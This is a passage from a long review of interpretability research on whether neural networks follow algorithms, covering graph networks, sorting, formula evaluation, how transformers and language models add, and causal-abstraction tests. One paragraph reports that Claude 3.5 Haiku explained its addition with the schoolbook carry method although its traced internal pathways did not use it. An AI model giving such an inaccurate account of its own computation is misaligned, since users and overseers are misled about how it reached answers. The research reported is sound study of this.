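| Independent set (no two chosen nodes share an edge) | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity (distance to the farthest node) | – | 83.0 | 100 |

A single discrete network trained on all six tasks also made no mistakes. Without the rounding, the network did no better than the ordinary ones, even though it still stored numbers separately.

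### Checking every transition

The restrictions allow a complete check of the trained network. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, and both come from a finite set. In breadth-first search, with one message from a neighbour, there are four combinations of the node's state and the sender's state, and the list for edges is similarly short. One can run the trained weights on every combination and compare the results with the algorithm's.

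The choice of sender must be checked separately, because a node in a larger graph may have more neighbours than any node in training. For breadth-first search, it is enough to check that an undiscovered node always gives a higher attention score to a discovered neighbour than to an undiscovered one, which again means comparing only a few pairs of states. One must also confirm that having the best number raises a neighbour's score for every pair of states.

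Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report checking their trained networks this way by hand, and conclude that the networks follow the algorithms on graphs of every size. The transition rule is in effect a lookup table, but it lists steps rather than answers for particular graphs, so it works for any number of nodes. How the network computes an entry internally doesn't matter, because the table covers every possible input to a step.

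Like the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, this supports the claim that a network carries out the algorithm's steps, but for six tasks instead of one. The guarantee applies to a network only after someone has checked it, because training may not find the right table. It also covers the transitions but not the decision to stop, because the length of the algorithm's own run determines the number of steps.

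The restrictions make the network somewhat less expressive. For example, a node that receives one message at a time can't average its neighbours' values in a single step. Some CLRS-30 algorithms also use hints about the whole graph. This design leaves those hints out, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had to change the hints for depth-first search.

### Six states for insertion sort

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* found that the standard sorting network often reached its answer early. It also adapts the discrete design to make a network follow insertion sort. Mylonas and Spyropoulos connect each position in the list only to its neighbours, so a number can move just one place per step, unlike in the CLRS-30 hints.

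Every position has one of six states. The state j marks where the current insertion began, and "next j" marks where the next one will begin. The number being inserted is at k, and i is the position to its left. When an insertion begins, j and k are the same position, which has its own state. All other positions have the state "nothing". The table shows the number 3 moving into place in the list used earlier.

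| List | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | – | – | i | j and k | next j | 5 > 3, swap |
| 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | – | i | k | j | next j | 4 > 3, swap |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | i | k | – | j | next j | 2 < 3, stop |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | – | – | – | i | j and k | 5 > 1, swap |

The network doesn't learn to compare numbers. Each connection between neighbours carries a bit that states whether the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. From this bit and the two states, a small learned network computes a gate g for each direction, and the number at position v becomes

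s_new(v) = Σ g(u,v)·s(u) + (1 − Σ g(u,v))·s(v),

where the sums run over v's neighbours u. In the first row, the gates between positions 3 and 4 should both be 1 and all others 0. Position 3 then takes the 3 and position 4 takes the 5. During training a gate can have a value such as 0.9, which would put 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 at position 3. In testing, the network rounds every gate to 0 or 1, so numbers move without changing.

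Deciding when an insertion has finished requires information from further away. In the second and third rows, position 5 has the same state and the same neighbour, but it must stay "next j" after the second row and become "j and k" after the third. Its next state depends on the result of a comparison elsewhere in the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore add a virtual node, which collects information from all connections through a softmax average and sends the result to every position. They use an additional training target to train the virtual node to indicate whether the current insertion continues or stops.

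After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and all its intermediate states were correct. A random list of 128 numbers needs 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the network applied its rule correctly over runs far longer than those in training. When trained without the additional target for the virtual node, it sorted no lists, even of length 16. Its states were just as discrete and the necessary information was still available, but the network didn't learn to use it.

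By the time training begins, the designers have already supplied much of insertion sort:

| Part of the algorithm | What the designers supplied | What training had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Which numbers can change places | Connections between neighbours only | – |
| Comparing numbers | The result of every comparison | What to do with the result |
| Moving numbers | A gate that replaces a number with a neighbour's | When to open the gate |
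| Loop variables | Six states, and the correct one at every step | The rule for the next state |
| End of an insertion | A virtual node and its correct output at every step | How to detect the end from the comparisons |

The gate's inputs have at most 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 combinations, few enough to check them all. The virtual node is harder to check for every length because the number of connections in its softmax average grows with the list, from 30 at length 16 to 254 at length 128. If this shrinks the weight on the relevant comparison, the network could still fail on longer lists. The perfect test scores at lengths 64 and 128 therefore don't provide the guarantee that comes from checking the graph networks.

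### A transformer that reduces formulas

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a small transformer to evaluate Boolean formulas written as text, with brackets around every operation. The transformer applies a single layer repeatedly. A formula corresponds to a Boolean circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so if a circuit reuses an output, its formula must repeat the part that computes it.

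They first chose weights that make the layer evaluate all the most deeply nested brackets in one pass. For the first of the two "exclusive or" circuits described earlier, with both inputs equal to 1, the passes are:

| Pass | Formula before the pass | Operations evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((1 OR 1) AND (NOT (1 AND 1))) | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 2 | ((1 OR 1) AND (NOT 1)) | 1 OR 1 = 1 and NOT 1 = 0 |
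| 3 | (1 AND 0) | 1 AND 0 = 0 |

In each pass, the network counts +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one to find the deepest level. It counts once from each end, so that the closing brackets at that level are included. Attention then adds up the codes for the operator and its inputs separately within each bracketed part at that level. The sum shows which symbols occur but not their order, which is enough for AND and OR. A small feedforward network looks up the result from eight possible cases, three each for AND and OR and two for NOT. The layer writes the result at the operator's position, blanks the rest of that part, and leaves everything outside it unchanged.

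Each pass removes one level, so the number of passes equals the circuit's depth, and the network stops when no brackets remain. Ito and colleagues prove that this works for formulas of any depth. Of the construction's 280 parameters, 7 count brackets, 56 direct attention, and 217 belong to the lookup network. Ito and colleagues trained the lookup network on the eight cases instead of setting its parameters by hand.

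They then trained the same architecture from random weights on formulas of depth one and two. They kept the attention and the symbols discrete during training by using straight-through estimation, in which the network computes its output with rounded values but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding. They did the same for arithmetic modulo 10, with 924 parameters, and for ListOps, with 4,416. ListOps consists of nested operations on digits, such as (MAX (MIN 8 3 5) (SM 4 7 6)), where SM adds modulo 10. This example reduces to (MAX 3 7) and then to 7.

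Training succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on Boolean formulas, all 10 on arithmetic and 9 of 10 on ListOps. The successful networks solved every test problem, at depths from 3 to 30 and lengths up to 41,389 tokens. They learned exactly the same bracket-counting weights as the hand-built version but often different attention weights, so several settings of the attention weights evidently work equally well.

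The training targets are final results, not intermediate states. But a formula of depth one takes one pass, so its final result is also the correct result of a single step. For Boolean logic, the training set contains every such formula and therefore the whole lookup table. A 1 computed in one pass has the same code as a 1 in the original formula, so the next pass can use the same table.

Standard transformers with a repeated layer did much worse with the same training. In the runs that learned depths one and two, accuracy at depth three was 50% to 61% on Boolean formulas, where guessing gives 50%, and 10% to 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%. So the brackets alone don't make it easy to generalise to deeper nesting. But the standard networks also had no built-in bracket counter and no restriction on which tokens could exchange information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect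 of discrete states.

The design also limits which tasks the network can do. Because the attention sum ignores order, the network could not distinguish 5 − 3 from 3 − 5. Ito and colleagues note that the network also needs brackets to mark the structure and doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

### Exact execution and readable states

Discrete states don't guarantee that a network learns a general rule. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks with discrete states to perform breadth-first search without hints, and none reached a perfect validation score. The best networks with k node states mostly used them to label each node's distance from the source, which worked for roughly the first k layers of nodes and failed further out. A network with only two node states has too few for such labels, and the researchers argue that a perfect score on varied graphs with so few states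 would show that the rule works on graphs of any size.

Hints are not always necessary. Mohsenvand's cold blocks, which pass on only bits and train from final answers, were right on every official test input for nine of the 12 tasks whose answers depend only on comparisons. Like the sorting network, they have some built-in parts, such as certain comparisons between numbers. But no training target specifies what the learned bits mean, and those bits need not match any variable in the textbook algorithm. Similarly, the proofs for the family-relation blocks show that the answers are right at every size, but not that the blocks follow a particular published procedure.

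The state "discovered" is easy to interpret in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network because they defined it and trained the network to use it. This is therefore not evidence that a network without such constraints has a hidden "discovered" state. The network had to learn the rule for moving between states, and it learned the wrong rule when the virtual node lacked its target. The successful networks show that gradient descent can learn such a rule exactly under these constraints. Ordinary networks may reach their answers quite differently, as the early-finishing sorting network suggests.

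The constraints also bring back much of the algorithmic bottleneck that Veličković and Blundell wanted to remove, because an encoder for raw traffic data would again have to produce one number per edge. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave the use of discrete networks on noisy, high-dimensional data to future work.

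## How transformers and language models add

Ordinary transformers are not restricted to discrete states, and language models usually learn arithmetic from text without anyone prescribing the steps. Addition is a useful test of whether they still compute in discrete steps, such as adding each column and carrying in the schoolbook method.

### Addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 after reaching a fixed value p, like hours on a clock. With p = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer does this. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For p = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

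The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it needs two trigonometric identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°. Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles with other spacings and adds up the scores. For p = 12, a spacing of 150° would work well as a second circle:

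| Distance from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a spacing of 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with a spacing of 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores only half as much as the correct one.

Nanda and colleagues' main network added modulo 113 and used five frequencies. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and, long after fitting those, got nearly all the others right. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the test loss, so the remaining 5% was apparently mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. *Progress measures* reports that the rotation mechanism formed gradually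 before accuracy on new pairs jumped. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned to add from pictures.

### Clock and pizza

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the "clock". They found that a standard one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59 used it. They also trained a network with fixed attention weights, so that it always attended equally to both numbers. The clock needs learned attention to multiply cosines and sines, so this second network used a different method, which they call the "pizza".

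The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 modulo 12, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

The method's weakness is that the average moves towards the centre as the two points get further apart. For 0 and 1 it is 0.97 from the centre, and for 10 and 3 only 0.26. For opposite pairs, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, it is exactly at the centre, even though the two pairs have different sums. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be closer together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and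 91.4% with three.

This weakness also made it possible to identify the pizza method. A formula in which scores shrink as the two points move apart explained over 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, measured one circle at a time. The clock formula still explained about 75%, although the network wasn't using the clock method. A formula can therefore explain most of the variation in a network's output and still describe the wrong method.

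As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to learned, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Many perfectly accurate networks may have used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

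Finding circles in a network also doesn't show which method it uses. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer adds numbers and variables, and the inputs to its neurons almost exactly match a sum of two cosines. A neuron would also receive such a sum from the average of two points on a circle, so the match alone doesn't show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

Researchers can miss a circular method if they put the numbers in the wrong order. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, without the few that stand out in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern is simple if one writes each number as a power of the same base and orders the numbers by exponent. Multiplication then becomes rotation, because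 multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and gets 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

### Carrying digits from left to right

In the modular networks, each number is a single symbol, so adding them involves no carrying. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, gave a one-layer transformer five-digit numbers one digit at a time. It writes the answer from left to right, so it can't use the right-to-left schoolbook order and has to compute carries from the later columns before writing their digits.

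The network finds the thousands digit with three attention heads, each reading a different column. One adds the two thousands digits without any carry. Another determines whether the hundreds digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9. The third determines whether the tens digits produce a carry, which affects the thousands digit only when the hundreds digits add up to exactly 9. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of results, and Quirke and Barez think the network stores the correct digit for each. They didn't test this directly, but they disabled the heads one at a time. On sums without carries, disabling the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

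The method explains why the network gets 45 + 55 right but not 445 + 555. In the first sum, the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits produce a carry, so the hundreds digit is 1. In the second, the hundreds and tens digits both add up to 9, so the carry from the ones column should make the thousands digit 1, but the heads responsible for that digit don't attend to the ones column. With random digits, this case occurs in about one sum in 220. Quirke and Barez predicted the failure from their analysis and then confirmed it, which is better evidence for their account than a close fit to sums the network gets right.

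Small transformers can overcome this problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report a transformer that adds long numbers and has no known failures in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They checked that its method handles rare cases.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent numbers partly with circles, even though such models' training text contains explanations of the schoolbook method. The models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. In all three, nine values describe much of a number's representation: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the circles and the straight line for the number itself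 form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

The number 17, for example, is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10, and position 17 on the circle for 100. It is only 3.6° from 18 on the largest circle but opposite it on the smallest. The small circles therefore help to separate neighbouring numbers, much like the second spacing in the modular example.

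To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in a vector for the right one. The model's own vector raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. A vector rebuilt from the nine directions that capture the most variation raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect.

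They also traced how GPT-J combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. A few attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. One per cent of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted periodic formulas preserved about 75% of their performance.

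Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but their evidence for the helix is stronger than their evidence for the algorithm. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the pizza algorithm or a lookup table could also produce a helix for the sum. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

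### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For example, on the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and favours every answer in that range. If another neuron favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would have support from both. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models answer by adding up many such hints, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

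The researchers used activation patching to find a subnetwork that retained 96% of the model's normalised score for the correct answer, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for a similarly high score. The researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to types of heuristic they had defined by hand. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that heuristic applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems.

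These experiments show that the neurons matter, and roughly when each one is active. However, the 96% comes only from problems the model had solved, so it doesn't explain the errors. The patterns also don't rule out a common method behind the neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and a clock or pizza network could contain one too. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted periodic formulas to neurons in GPT-J, one of the same models.

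### Approximate sums and exact last digits

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with a network of features, units that respond to recognisable patterns, and calculated how strongly each feature influenced other features and the answer.

One pathway added rough values of the two numbers to get about 92, while a parallel pathway used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum for this to work. The method doesn't carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens, because the estimate already includes both numbers in full.

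The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 also responded when the model was predicting the year of an academic citation. The journal was at volume 36, and adding 36 to 1959 gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model also uses the last-digit pathway outside arithmetic exercises. The tracing doesn't show what share of all additions the two pathways explain, and the replacement network only approximated the original MLPs.

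When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The traced pathways did not use this method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add through a separate process.

This mismatch concerns an explanation the model gave after answering, but a carry that a model writes out before answering can affect the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of written addition and distinguishes passages that compute a carry from later passages that use it.

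### One adder for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the circles in Llama 3.1 8B further by asking it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though months form a circle of twelve in its representations, so it could rotate directly from August to February.

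Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving internal states between questions. The state from 6 + 8 made the model answer a question about months with "February", and the state from "six months after August" made it complete an addition problem with 14. Transfers from months to addition gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never gave a month. The circles they found repeat after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. A neuron that favoured answers between 10 and 20 would distinguish the two numbers, so this mistake is good evidence that the circles carry the sum.

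The addition takes place mostly in layer 18. Disabling 28 neurons in that layer's MLP, 0.2% of its neurons, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling the rest of the MLP and keeping those 28 left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle, and the neurons in each group together indicate the sum's position on that circle.

One neuron shows how this might work. It multiplies a value that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a value that is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. It would therefore respond to six hours after 15:00. Nikankin and colleagues could reasonably call this a heuristic, but the neuron also supplies part of the sum on the circle for 5. It performs the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. In ordinary addition, however, both of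 the values that each of the 28 neurons multiplies depend on both numbers, so the roles of the two values are less clear.

Feucht and colleagues could also change the answer by moving the sum's position on the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, their shorter account for Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. They also haven't worked out how the model turns 14 into February, a conversion that seems to cause many of its mistakes. In 63% of transfers from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the transferred state still produced the correct sum.

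### Carries in longer sums

Most of these experiments used numbers short enough to be single tokens. A longer number spans several tokens, so the model has to combine results across them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined language models adding several numbers at once. In 48 + 37 + 26, the ones add up to 21, so the last digit is 1 and the carry into the tens column is 2. The models' internal states were grouped by the digit the model was about to write, and each group was divided into subgroups by the incoming carry.

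So information about carries is present, but the model may not use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that researchers in an earlier study could read carries from a model's states but didn't show that the carries affected the answer. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues that proposes how they might. They suggest that the carry is a continuous signal and that noise can push it over the boundary between two digits, which would explain why answers to ten-digit additions are often off by one.

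A transformer can also learn to represent the carry explicitly. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained on suitably formatted multiplication data represents the incoming carry as a position on a ring. The paper suggests that large language models may rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

### Heuristics or a parallel algorithm?

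One reading of these results is that language models have no algorithm for addition and instead combine many learned patterns, which often produce the right answer but don't guarantee it. Nikankin and colleagues mention similar findings that a transformer trained to predict legal moves in a board game also used many heuristics.

The other reading is that the models use an algorithm that works in parallel with continuous values, which researchers would miss if they looked for columns and carries. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the adder in Llama this way. Each of its calculations leaves several possible answers, but together they narrow them to one. Finding a sum's remainders separately and then combining them is a legitimate procedure, although schools don't teach it.

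For short sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the second reading seems better supported. The neurons divide up by circle, and those circles would explain the answers that are 100 too high. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* goes too far in calling the algorithm "truly general and reliable". Llama got only 82% of the month questions right, even when the interval was at most a year, and the evidence covers only small numbers in one model. Using the same adder for months and hours also doesn't show how the adder works, because a model could reuse a lookup table just as easily.

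Wrong answers could help distinguish some of the methods. In two-digit sums, if a model added columns but mishandled the carry, its answer would be 10 too low when the ones column produced a carry and 10 too high when it didn't. If a model combined an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum, its answer could also be off by 10, but in either direction, whether or not there was a carry.

A lookup table for last digits and a rotation are harder to tell apart, because both give 5 for 6 + 9. Researchers could place an input halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle for 10 and measure the sum's position right after layer 18. The sum should move by half a step if the model uses a rotation, but jump from one entry to another if it uses a table with sharp boundaries.

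Researchers could also train a model on text with no sums that add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A lookup table would then have no entry for that pair, but a rotation learned from the other digits should still give 5 as the last digit. Removing all such sums from a large language model's training data would be impractical, since they also appear in tables and citations. A smaller model trained on controlled text would be easier to test.

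## Whether one algorithm can be attributed to a network

The tests suggested for addition compare two named methods, a rotation and a lookup table. Zhong and colleagues could likewise tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm because they had a formula for each. But a network that passes the test for one method might also pass tests for others that nobody has tried. In very small networks, researchers can try nearly all the possible methods.

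### Interchange interventions

The usual test is to check whether changing a variable in a proposed algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For example, one algorithm for the exclusive or of two bits x and y computes P = x OR y and Q = x AND y, and then answers P AND NOT Q. The compiled network described earlier has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂. Let P, Q and the answer be 1 whenever h₁, h₂ and the output, respectively, are above 0.5.

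| Input | P | h₁ | Q | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An interchange intervention patches an activation in the network, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and compares their answers. Both run on a base input, but with h₂ in the network and Q in the algorithm set to the values they take on a source input. If the base is 1, 1 and the source is 0, 1, the patched h₂ is 0, so the network's output changes from 0 to 2, which counts as 1. In the algorithm, P stays at 1 and Q becomes 0, so the answer is also 1.

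Each of the two variables has 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and the network and the algorithm give the same output for all 32. Researchers call the share of matching outputs the interchange intervention accuracy. If the outputs match under every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The alignment map is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Here it only compares single neurons with 0.5, but a variable can also depend on several neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network in which one neuron computes ReLU(a − b) and another computes ReLU(b − a). Both are 0 exactly when a and b are equal, so the pair represents equality though neither neuron does alone. Trained networks often spread a variable over a whole layer. Distributed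 alignment search, a method from 2024, therefore learns a rotation of the layer's activations and swaps some of the rotated coordinates instead of individual neurons.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for all the explanations that pass the standard tests. They first removed neurons and connections in every possible way, and found that 85 of the resulting subnetworks still computed XOR without error.

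They then read each subnetwork as a Boolean circuit, layer by layer. A neuron could count as a gate if some threshold split its activations into 0s and 1s determined by the values in the previous layer. The subnetworks had an average of 536 such readings each, and 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and trying every assignment of their gates to sets of neurons. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places. The search found 159 perfect minimal mappings in total, meaning ones that no larger perfect mapping covers.

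The 45,543 readings passed a weaker test than the 159 mappings, because they only had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs without interventions. The two-neuron network shows how extra readings can arise. Its first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The second threshold doesn't work in that network, because each neuron would then have the same bit for the input (0, 0) as for (0, 1), although the two inputs require different answers. In a larger network, another neuron can distinguish those inputs, so both thresholds can work.

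For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one subnetwork, and many of these barely differ. In four of them, the last neuron receives the bits 1, 0 or 0, 1 but never two equal bits, so "copy the second bit," "negate the first bit" and two other gates all fit. If readings count as the same whenever they give every neuron the same bit on all four inputs, only six of the 24 remain. Any two of these six still give some neuron different bits on at least one input.

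The algorithms that fit this second network are also essentially one method, in two cases with a redundant extension. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings to the network, with 12 mappings in total. Two of them, (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) and NOT ((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)), use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each intermediate bit counts as 1. The other two compute XOR in the same way and then combine it with another copy of x OR y, which does not change the result. The method's location is still ambiguous, because either of two neurons can serve as the OR gate.

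### Larger networks and other training settings

More neurons made the ambiguity much worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one reading. The counts of readings are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest subnetworks.

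However, the original network, with 159 mappings, is an extreme case. In one comparison, small networks trained on single gates had an average of 9.9 perfect mappings across an average of 2.7 formulas.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the gates had to share neurons, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. Training until the loss was 0.00001 or lower slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Noisy training inputs cut the average number of perfect subnetworks from 52 to 29, but the readings per subnetwork rose from about 2,300 to 16,400. Making some inputs more common than others had no significant effect on the formulas or mappings. Even untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

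Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but researchers can search a small part of one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 subnetworks of the small final part that worked on the training images. Each one, combined with the whole first part, forms a working subnetwork of the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

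### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

These searches used simple alignment maps, mostly thresholds on individual neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network for the same task, under five assumptions:

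1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. Large networks usually have enough neurons to meet the fourth.

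The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and write it into one coordinate. It writes a code for the input into the spare coordinates, so no information is lost. For example, it could translate the activations for the input 0, 1 into P = 1 and a code meaning "0, 1".

Suppose an intervention changes P to 0. No input produces P = 0 together with that code, so the map's builder can translate this combination back into any unused activations. The builder chooses activations for which the network outputs 0, because the algorithm outputs 0 when P is 0. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The network need not compute x OR y anywhere, because the map computes it using what is effectively a lookup table of inputs and of the network's responses to unusual activations. Sutter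 and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting".

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. To see what can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of reversible neural networks. In their first task, a network is given two pairs of vectors and must determine whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or neither matching. When the maps were rotations, an algorithm that first checks each pair fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer. The same algorithm fitted all layers almost perfectly when the maps were reversible networks, which are more powerful, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on the choice of map. The more powerful maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and does the rest in one step,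 stayed near 50% with every map they tried, probably because the maps were still too small.

Further experiments used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. Powerful maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the ability must have come from the maps.

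Accuracy was low in one case, when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The map had evidently learned to handle particular names and had not found a variable that the model used for names in general.

### The dilemma over linear maps

One possible solution is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too simple for the construction in the proof. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. This makes the linear results seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that impression formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

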